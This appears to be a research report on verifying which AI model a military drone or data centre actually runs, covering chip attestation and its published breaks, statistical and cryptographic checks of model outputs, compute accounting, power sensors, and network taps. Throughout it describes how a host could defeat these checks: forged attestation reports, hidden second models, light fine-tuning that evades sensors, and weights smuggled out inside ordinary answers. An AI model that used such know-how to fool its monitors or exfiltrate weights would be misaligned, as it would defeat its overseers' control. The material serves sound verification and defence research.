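The inspector's confidence in a report depends on the company that made the chip. Duddu and He state that their parties trust the manufacturer and accept any report signed with its key. This is reasonable for two businesses that rent a server, but less so for China if an American company made the root of trust in an American drone, since the US government might persuade or compel that company to certify false keys. The inspector then has to trust equipment that the other side may have rigged, as with the devices for measuring warheads.

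An honest manufacturer can also fail to protect the secrets in its chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. Someone who has that secret can forge reports that an inspector cannot distinguish from the chip's own. The paper calls protecting such secrets the cornerstone of confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in trusted execution environments.

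### Attacks on server chips in 2025 and 2026

Intel sells two trusted execution environments for servers, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. Since 2025, researchers have defeated all three, mostly with cheap equipment.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard; under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects |
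| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software; under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key and signed false reports |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit and control of the server's software; $159 in parts | Obtained a valid TDX report with a false measurement |
| Mior, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software, with no physical access | Forged valid reports |

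KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, reported the device's cost. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment to extract the Intel key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign a report for any processor, so a host that compromised one server could use its key to sign reports for many others. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads that appeared protected but were not.

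DDRop is the attack closest to what an inspector of AI models would fear, because a host could use it to present a hidden model as the declared one. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine, which could contain any software, and obtained a genuine signed report showing the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's optional, stronger memory-protection mode does not prevent this. The attacker needs a single visit to install the hardware, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones had only read data. That is a setback for Intel's plan to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond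 Rapids*.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical attacks of this type fall outside the protection they had promised. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigation, as it had also decided for *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically, and that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update.

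AMD has repaired other flaws. In December 2025 it released updates for a weakness that an attacker needs physical access to exploit, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classes the attack as outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist. At about the same time, it began releasing the fixes listed in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* for a fault in how the processor directs data. XCA's *Mior* (2026) then exploited the routing in a new way. An inspector who relies on commercial chips has to keep up with such discoveries, and may learn about one long after the host does.

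Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse particular machines, and notes that closely guarded sites resist physical attacks better. These remedies protect a customer from outsiders and from dishonest operators elsewhere, but they do little for an inspector whose host owns the data centre, because the guards work for the host.

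Most small drones do not contain these server processors, so the attacks are not direct evidence about an on-board model. But smaller chips have also had serious flaws. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console and in the Jetson TX1, a module for robots and drones. Anyone with a USB cable could get past secure boot, and Nvidia could not repair chips it had already sold. A host can work on a drone for as long as it likes, and can destroy a hundred of them in a laboratory while it learns how to extract a key.

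### Enclosures, vetted chips and the weapon release

Designers can make physical attacks harder by enclosing the processor in sensors that erase its keys if anyone cuts through them. Banks have long used such enclosures to protect the keys behind card payments. In November 2026, AMD announced a version for chips small enough to go in a weapon, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chips have a second layer of silicon bonded to the back, and they will not start if someone tampers with or removes it. AMD lists defence systems among the uses. The fastest chip can do up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, far more than a small detector needs. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

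This would help a force whose drones may fall into enemy hands, but it does not settle whether a rival should trust AMD. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They call for open designs for secure boot, trusted execution and tamper-proofing, vetted by experts from all sides, and for ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its design. They also propose small computing clusters that both parties physically secure. Most of this does not exist yet, and they expect that states could get around on-chip verification until research has made substantial progress. Their report is about data centres with thousands of AI chips, but a drone's root of trust needs the same vetting.

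The task is easier if the root of trust is a separate chip, because it only has to hash and sign and can be much simpler than the processor that runs the network. A host and an inspector could agree on an old or open design, buy a batch and scan a random sample. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for drones if a scan always reveals a rigged chip. The chip would still need to hash the weights that the weapon actually uses. One solution is to put it on the only path between the drone's storage and the processor, so that all weights pass through it when they load. The inspector would then have to confirm that there is no other path.

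Attestation could also control the weapon directly, which would address the second computer. The release circuit would act as an inspector on board:

1. Before an attack, the release circuit sends the mission computer a fresh challenge.
2. The mission computer's root of trust returns a signed report that covers the programs, the weights and the settings.
3. The release circuit compares the report with a list of approved values, which the host and the inspector loaded together.
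4. If they match, the circuit accepts a signed order from that computer, and from no other, for the next second or so.

This needs no radio link, because both the challenge and the answer stay inside the drone. A hidden computer could still steer the drone but not drop the bomb. If a munition attacks by flying into its target, its flight controller would also have to reject unsigned steering commands.

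Even then, a hidden computer between the camera and the mission computer could alter the pictures so that the declared model labels an ambulance as a truck and orders the attack. To prevent this, the camera would have to sign its frames, and inspectors would have another component to vet. The host might also replace the release circuits with ones that skip the check, so inspectors would need to seal these circuits and take a few apart.

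Armed forces may dislike a circuit that can stop a weapon from firing, because a failed check in combat could get people killed. But there is a precedent: since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that prevent detonation without the right code. Those locks serve the weapons' owner, however. An army would probably be much more reluctant to accept a circuit whose list of approved software it could change only with a rival's consent.

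### What each inspector can conclude

A force checking its own fleet should use attestation, and has little reason to wait for better chips. It can record each processor's public key on delivery, so that it can reject reports from unknown machines. It can then check every drone after each update and again before launch. This would take seconds per drone and catch nearly all the mistakes and unauthorised changes that the force worries about. The measurement has to include the model's weights and settings. Each drone should also have its own key, so that an enemy who captures one and extracts its key can't imitate the rest. A contractor who builds the whole drone could still install a second computer, so the force should take some drones apart to look for one.

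A supplier is an intermediate case. If its model runs on a customer's server, a signed report from a chip that neither party made is good evidence that the server loaded the model the contract allows. The report is weaker evidence if the customer is willing to tamper with its own hardware, and it does not reveal copies on other machines.

A valid report from the host's drone currently gives a rival state only weak evidence of what software the drone runs. The host has the hardware, along with the time and laboratories to tamper with it, and may control the company that made the chip. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use, fifteen of which rely on technology already on sale. It found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could cheat by subverting attestation or lying about which model it has deployed,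 among other ways.

Giving every drone its own key would force the host to defeat each drone separately, but this would not deter a state. If a hidden second computer costs $100, fitting them to a thousand drones costs $100,000. A rival could begin to rely on attestation only if both sides had vetted the root of trust, the weapon could not fire without it, and inspectors could choose drones at random and take them apart to look for a hidden computer.

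## Recognising a model from its outputs

An inspector who cannot trust a chip's signed report can examine the model's outputs instead. Most research on this comes from the market for online access to language models, where customers see only the returned text and the seller can save money by secretly running a smaller or more compressed model. Anthropic warns in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, even if the answers are good. Inspectors therefore need either many answers or extra information from the host, such as the random numbers it used or a mathematical proof.

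### Statistical tests and fingerprint prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. Two answers from the same model to the same question therefore usually differ, so the inspector has to compare sets of answers.

In *Model Equality Testing*, published in 2025, Gao, Liang and Guestrin put the same prompts many times to the service under test and to a trusted copy of the declared model. They need a measure of how similar two answers are, which can be as simple as the share of positions where both have the same character. The test then computes:

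D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets came from one model, D should be close to zero. To find out how much D varies by chance, the inspector shuffles all the answers into two random groups, computes D again, and repeats this many times. With about ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected the median alteration 77 per cent of the time. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

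The inspector needs only a copy of the model and a host that answers questions. But Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the test fails if the host uses another model for a fifth of requests or fewer. A host can also tune a substitute so that its outputs look right on average. One simple test measures how probable the tokens in an answer are, on average, under the declared model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compressed a model, then adjusted its temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, until this average matched the original's. The simple test then did little better than guessing.

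Fingerprint prompts are questions to which the declared model gives a distinctive answer. An owner can plant them during training. In 2018, Adi, Baum and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures unrelated to their task. With ten possible labels, a model trained separately would match about ten of the 100 by luck, so a model that matched 90 would almost certainly descend from one trained this way. The planted answers mostly survived further training. An inspector can also look for questions that existing models already answer differently. In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese used eight questions to tell 42 versions of language models apart with over 95 per cent accuracy.

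A planted fingerprint suits a supplier who wants to know whether a customer's model descends from its own weights, since the mark can remain after fine-tuning. For the same reason, it is much weaker evidence that the model is unchanged. The fingerprint is also a benign backdoor, and it works only while it stays secret. Once an inspector has asked the question that triggers it, the host can save the question and write a few lines of code that return the right answer whichever model is running.

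### Why the same model gives different answers

Re-execution is more precise. The inspector runs the declared model again on recorded inputs and checks whether it gives the recorded outputs. A single difference doesn't prove that the model was changed, because computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

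A model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and different chips split these sums among their parallel circuits differently. The order of addition may also change on a single chip when the server is busier, because the software groups requests together. This usually shifts a token's score only slightly, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always took the highest-scoring token.

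Software that fixes the order of the additions can remove most of this variation, but only if the host and the inspector use the same chip and the same program. Otherwise the inspector has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

### Re-execution with a tolerance

DiFR's main method removes the deliberate randomness, so that only rounding noise is left:

1. The host and the inspector agree on a seed, a number from which a program can generate the same "random" numbers every time.
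2. At each step, the host's model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ. The sampling program adds T × gᵢ, where T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. It picks the token with the highest total.
3. Later, the inspector runs the declared model over the prompt and the finished answer, and calculates the same totals.
4. For each token in the answer, the inspector subtracts the total of the host's token from the highest total. If the host picked the expected token, the difference is zero.
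5. The inspector caps extreme differences, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose the inspector's totals are 5.5 for "van" and 5.1 for "truck". A host that reports "van" scores zero, and one that reports "truck" scores 0.4, the difference between the totals. Rounding might change a total by 0.01, but this can change which token ranks first only if two tokens are almost tied, and then the penalty for reporting the other one is tiny.

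The inspector needs the weights, the settings, the seed, and the exact inputs and outputs. The host does no extra work. The inspector's run is typically three to five times as fast as the original, because a model can process a finished text in parallel.

Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with eight billion weights and one with 30 billion, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Honest runs matched the inspector's expected token over 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers rounded a model's weights to four bits each, they could distinguish it almost perfectly from the original within 300 tokens, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

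The largest model was also the noisiest. When the researchers accepted outputs from two types of chip as honest, they could no longer reliably detect a change in its temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. They also missed a bug that made the model choose at random between the top two tokens 1 per cent of the time. Both became detectable again when the host and inspector used the same chips and software, or when the scoring gave more weight to rare, large differences. One widely used software package ran the declared model, but its outputs differed about as much as those produced with compressed memory, so the researchers left it out of their main honest set.

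More data helps the inspector distinguish an altered model from random noise, but the amount needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller. If the outputs of honest runs differ from the inspector's on 2 per cent of tokens and an altered model's differ on 5 per cent, a standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 520 tokens to catch the altered model 95 per cent of the time with 1 per cent false alarms. If the altered model's outputs differ on 2.5 per cent of tokens, the inspector needs about 13,600. If an honest host might be using a chip whose noise is anywhere between 2 and 2.5 per cent, no number of tokens will show whether the model was altered with this measure.

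Karvonen and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, which could be harder to detect than compression. Compression changes every answer a little, but a detector lightly fine-tuned on one new vehicle may behave almost as before on all other pictures. The inspector would then find the change only by testing pictures of that vehicle.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A host can give the inspector more evidence per token by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *TOPLOC*, by Ong et al., records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens instead of 262 kilobytes for the full set. The inspector runs the declared model on the same text and compares its activations with the record. Ong et al. had no false alarms or misses in their own tests, but Karvonen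 and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold does not detect small changes such as compression. Karvonen and colleagues' version uses a random matrix known to both sides to mix all the activations into a short list of numbers. It needs only two tokens to detect four-bit compression and uses 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods.

The inspector does not need the seed for this method, but the host has to add code to its server. The method also has a serious gap, because the fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A host can generate an answer with any model, then run the finished text through the declared model and record a perfect fingerprint. This trick fails with a shared seed, because the tokens must also be the ones the declared model would have picked.

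*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to detecting the theft of a model's weights. An intruder who controls a server could smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. If any of four tokens would be acceptable, the choice among them can carry two hidden bits, but with a fixed seed usually only one token is acceptable, so the choice can carry none. The method was tested on four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, the intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. A supplier whose model runs on a customer's network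 would want such a check, but the customer would have to agree to keep the records.

### Proofs that do not need the weights

An inspector needs a model's weights to re-execute it, but a cryptographic proof removes this requirement. The proof relies on a principle similar to that of a test the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a host says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a table C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the inspector picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 1,400 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

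Modern systems extend random checks of this kind to every step of a model. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash but also lets the host prove statements about the contents. The host then records each intermediate value and proves that these values are consistent with one another. The proofs work with whole numbers, so most systems require the host to run a whole-number version of the model, which may answer differently from the original.

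In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used a single graphics processor to prove that answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost about six cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The inspector can check such a proof in 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. But the whole-number version of the model preferred the same token as the original at only 86 per cent of positions. The proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

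Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes, but that by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. Song reports that it takes 71 to 93 times as long as the same model normally needs to process its input, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. This is slow, but much faster than before. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster for each weight and token.

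Without a large graphics processor, proofs are still slow even for small models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million weights on 24 processor threads. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time, but the proof for part of a fairly narrow layer needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

The host can reduce the work by proving only a random part of the computation. It first seals a record of the whole computation so that it cannot change the chosen parts afterwards. Song's system does this with the model as the host normally runs it, without a whole-number version. Its default setting takes 315 samples and is designed to catch cases where at least half of the computation is wrong, so a host could get almost half of it wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth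 takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work. Even with a lighter setting and a model of only 0.6 billion weights, producing a proof took about 103 times as long as producing the answer. Song suggests proving one answer in a hundred.

Song also describes a system called *Seal, then Sample*, which took 21 minutes to prove five of the 163 blocks of a model with 70 billion weights. Spot checks like this work well if the host has replaced the whole model, because every block is then wrong. But if the host has altered only one block, a check of five random blocks will miss it 97 per cent of the time.

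Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced the host's work from minutes to milliseconds. The host seals all the model's activations. The inspector picks one output at random, recomputes it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those values at random and repeats the process back to the input. In tests on an image classifier (ResNet-18) and a language model (Llama-2-7B), the method always distinguished models that behaved very differently. It is not meant for models that behave alike. The researchers found that differences usually appear only in the later layers, so the inspector follows a whole path instead of checking values at random. The values the host reveals give away information about the model.

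Two other systems reduce the work of verification in different ways. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) checks only the layers that matter most to the output, so it may miss a change confined to other layers. It adds less than 1 per cent to the host's running time on a Llama model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a specially built model whose main part is easy to prove. It leaves the remaining calculations outside the proof and relies on a helper that does not collude with the host.

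### From chatbots to target detectors

None of these experiments involved a weapon or a network that draws boxes around objects in video. A drone's detector differs from a language model in ways that partly help the inspector. The detector makes no random choices, so there is no seed to agree on. It also gives each box a position and a score, which reveal more about the model than a single token does if the drone records them before rounding.

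Rounding noise should also be less of a problem. Many small processors run detectors in eight-bit whole numbers, and adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order. An inspector with the same type of board, the same software and the same pictures could then expect nearly identical outputs, and even light fine-tuning might show up on ordinary pictures. This inference from how the chips work would need testing on real boards.

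Each method also depends on things that one side may refuse to provide:

| Method | What the inspector must hold | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | A trusted copy of the model, or many answers from one | Answer questions |
| Fingerprint prompts | The secret prompts and the expected answers | Answer questions |
| Re-execution with a shared seed | The weights, settings, seed, and exact inputs and outputs | Use the agreed seed and keep records |
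| Activation fingerprints | The weights, and exact inputs and outputs | Add code that records the fingerprints |
| Full proof | A commitment to the weights, and the input and output | Compute the proof, usually for a whole-number version of the model |

To allow re-execution, the drone would have to store the original frames its detector processed, because the video it sends to its operator is compressed and has different pixels. A colour frame 640 pixels square takes about 1.2 megabytes, so a forty-minute flight at thirty frames a second would fill about 88 gigabytes. Keeping one frame a second needs only 3 gigabytes, but a host that knows which frames the drone keeps can run the declared model on those alone. One-way munitions and jammed links would leave gaps in the stored frames, as they would in sealed records of attacks.

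An inspector could avoid relying on the records by holding pictures in front of the drone's camera. This could reveal a different model but probably not a slightly altered one, because the light, the angle and the camera's noise would change the pixels far more than rounding changes the outputs.

The drone also could not prove its own computations in flight. In 2021, zkCNN, a system for image networks by Liu, Xie and Zhang, took 88 seconds to prove how a network with 15 million weights had classified one 32-by-32-pixel picture. Provers are much faster now, but even if proving took only 50 times as long as running the detector, as it does for Sable's language models, a forty-minute flight would take the mission computer 33 hours to prove. A force would have to select a few frames and prove the detector's output on them later, on a larger computer.

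### What a match means for each inspector

A force has everything it needs to check its own drones this way. After each update, it can run a few hundred stored pictures through every drone and compare the boxes the drone draws with reference outputs for that type of processor. The test takes seconds and can reveal faults that a hash of the model file misses, such as a damaged chip, a wrong setting or a bug in the program that shrinks the pictures. Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

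A supplier has the weights but usually not the inputs, which may be classified. It could ask the customer to run fingerprint prompts, or to re-execute a sample of recorded requests on the classified network and report only the score. Either check could reveal an honest mistake, but a customer that wanted to hide something could run the check on an unmodified copy of the model.

A rival state cannot re-run the model because it has neither the weights nor the inputs. Proofs are more promising. In principle, a host could prove that a model it had committed to produced a particular bounding box from a picture it had sealed, without revealing anything else about the model or the picture. This would serve as an information barrier without relying on a device that one side might have rigged. However, the proof would still be valid if the committed model had a hidden mode, and the host would still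 choose which pictures to seal.

The proof would also not show that the weapon acted on the box, since a hidden second model could be steering. Song writes that such a proof shows that the host possesses a correct computation, but not which processor carried it out. This limit matters little in commercial sales, for which these methods were made, because a seller that has to run the advertised model anyway saves no money by running a second one. It matters more for weapons, because a state that hides a second targeting model is not doing so to save money.

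## Monitoring the data centres behind military models

A state that hides a second targeting model still has to train and run it somewhere. A large model needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can find and count these chips much more easily than they can find a file, so much recent research on verifying AI agreements starts with the data centre. Inspectors try to confirm that the chips did the work the host declares and no other large job.

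Baker and colleagues divide this monitoring into four tasks. Inspectors check that each declared job happened as described, for example that a particular model produced a particular set of answers. They check that the job follows the agreed rules. They look for undeclared work in the data centres they know about, and they look for data centres they don't know about. A cheating host has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so a system that does three well and one badly offers little protection.

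### Accounting for the chips' time

To find undeclared work in a known data centre, inspectors can use compute accounting. They add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula a cloud company would use to audit each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

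Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a job achieves only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, and a thousand H100s running for thirty days would do about 10²⁴ operations. If the host's declared jobs add up to 9 × 10²³, about a tenth of the estimated operations are unaccounted for. The host may have run a hidden model, or the inspector may have assumed too high a utilisation.

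The total also can't be used to identify which model ran, because two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, would have the same total. A customer who wanted to hide a large job could split it among several cloud companies, which would have to share information to detect it.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle handle all four tasks by itself if fully developed. The table shows how they apply to verifying a model's identity.

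| Layer | How it works | What it could reveal about a model's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of the weights, code and inputs behind each result | Which weights produced an output, if the chip is trustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices record or hash data passing between chips or servers | Which model produced a sample of outputs, once an inspector re-executes them |
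| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, temperature or radio emissions | How much work the chips did and roughly what kind, but not which weights they used |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Which model is in use, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Contradictions in the host's account of its models |
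| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages or break into networks | Potentially anything, including a copy of the model |

Chip features give the most detail, but they depend on the same roots of trust that researchers have repeatedly broken. Parties that trust each other reasonably well already use some versions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

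Taps and sensors don't rely on the host's chips, and engineers could add many of them to existing data centres. However, a tap that captures all traffic between individual chips would require new networking hardware. Sensors have large margins of error. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that measuring a site's total energy use may reveal only large violations. A host could also hide its energy use by putting its data centre inside a power plant.

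The other three layers rely on people, and many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might talk, particularly for a reward. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A government can frighten its staff more than a bank can, so inspectors might need to meet employees regularly in person. These methods work less well for a small detector, which a few vetted engineers could train without telling anyone else.

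Baker and colleagues think taps, sensors and chip features all need substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

### Snapshots of a model's weights

An earlier scheme tried to make the chips keep evidence of what they had trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the following procedure:

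1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and saves a hash of the copy where the host cannot change it. If the moments were predictable, the host could load false weights just beforehand.
2. The host keeps a transcript of the training, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the saved hashes.
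4. For each hash, the host identifies the transcript that explains it. The two sides then repeat parts of the training to check that it leads to those weights.

This would identify a large model well. Even one chip's share of the weights contains millions of numbers, and another training run would almost certainly not reproduce them. Shavit suggests that snapshots could also identify a model in ordinary use, outside training.

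The number of inspections depends on how large a training run the inspectors want to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within thirty days of its end. If the run uses a small share of the host's chips, the formula then reduces to roughly:

inspections per year = 885 × (chips the host owns) ÷ (chip-days the run needs)

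Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 3,640 chip-days on H100s at peak speed. To catch a training run of that size by a host with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about thirty times as many chip-days, so examining 771 chips a year would be enough. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs that large, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

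An unsolved problem with the scheme is that the built-in software cannot easily distinguish neural-network training from the climate models and other scientific programs that data-centre chips also run. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the host agreed to have monitored.

### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

In a 2026 working draft, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to do without chips that both sides trust. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The draft assumes that host and inspector are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that each can enlist all its companies. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light, which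 they can examine under a microscope. The process works like this:

1. Taps on the network links around a group of AI servers hash everything that goes in or out, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through a fibre that splits, so the host receives the same signal as the inspector. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the taps sent nothing else. It also re-sends the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.
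3. The host stores the traffic and a list of which job each part belongs to. None of this leaves the site.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host feeds the matching traffic into an isolated area with at least three small clusters of computers, one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and re-executes the declared model on the recorded input. The clusters release a short verdict only if they agree.

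The fast processors that do the re-execution do not receive the host's declared answer, so a rigged processor cannot repeat it. To make the answers match exactly, the host records details that affect rounding, such as how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this method by exactly re-executing a language model with four billion weights, without needing the same type of chip.

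The inspector can rely on a small sample, however many outputs the data centre produces. If 3,000 checks find no misreporting, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the host misreported no more than 0.1 per cent of all outputs.

A hidden model could still process the declared inputs and send its results past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few thousand bits a second than to stop them entirely. That limit would stop a host from sending out large files quickly, but target lists are small. A position anywhere on Earth, accurate to a metre, takes about 50 bits, so a leak of 1,000 bits a second could carry twenty targets a second. To catch a hidden targeting model, inspectors would therefore have to rely more on detecting its extra computation.

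Nobody has built the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for the tap but leaves others to decide which jobs an agreement should allow. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. The draft does not settle how to install and power the equipment securely, or whether splitting light works at the speeds of the fastest links.

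### What the trials have measured

Sensors have produced the most concrete results so far. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering requests with a small language model, or training that model. Kimpson gave a detection program only the recordings of declared work (idling and answering requests) and had it raise an alarm at anything that looked different from them.

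On the day of the main test, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the model had only 168 million weights, and the simulated host did not adapt its evasion methods to the detector.

The method was easy to sabotage while the inspector was recording the declared work, because part of that recording sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 in this part, the detector missed all of the training that was hardest to distinguish from declared work and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be present for the recording and then test the detector with hidden training of their own. Reference warheads posed a similar problem.

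Two other trials in 2026 used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise training. According to Kimpson, accuracy was 97 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's trial and 98 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's. When the simulated host used a light form of fine-tuning and mixed it with other work, detection fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's trial and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's, where an additional test brought it back to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson did not test this tactic, which is unfortunate because a host that wanted to adapt a declared model to a new kind of target would probably use light fine-tuning.

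None of the three trials tested whether one model could be told from another. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. Two models with the same structure do the same sequence of arithmetic on different numbers, so a current sensor would probably detect little difference between them.

### From the data centre to the weapon

Data-centre monitoring works best for models that run remotely. If a command system sends intelligence reports to a large model in a monitored data centre, inspectors could rerun a sample of the queries to confirm which model produced the answers. But the host would have to allow monitoring equipment into a classified facility and store a record of everything its officers asked. An agreement might well exempt military data centres for this reason, and the host could then run any model it liked there.

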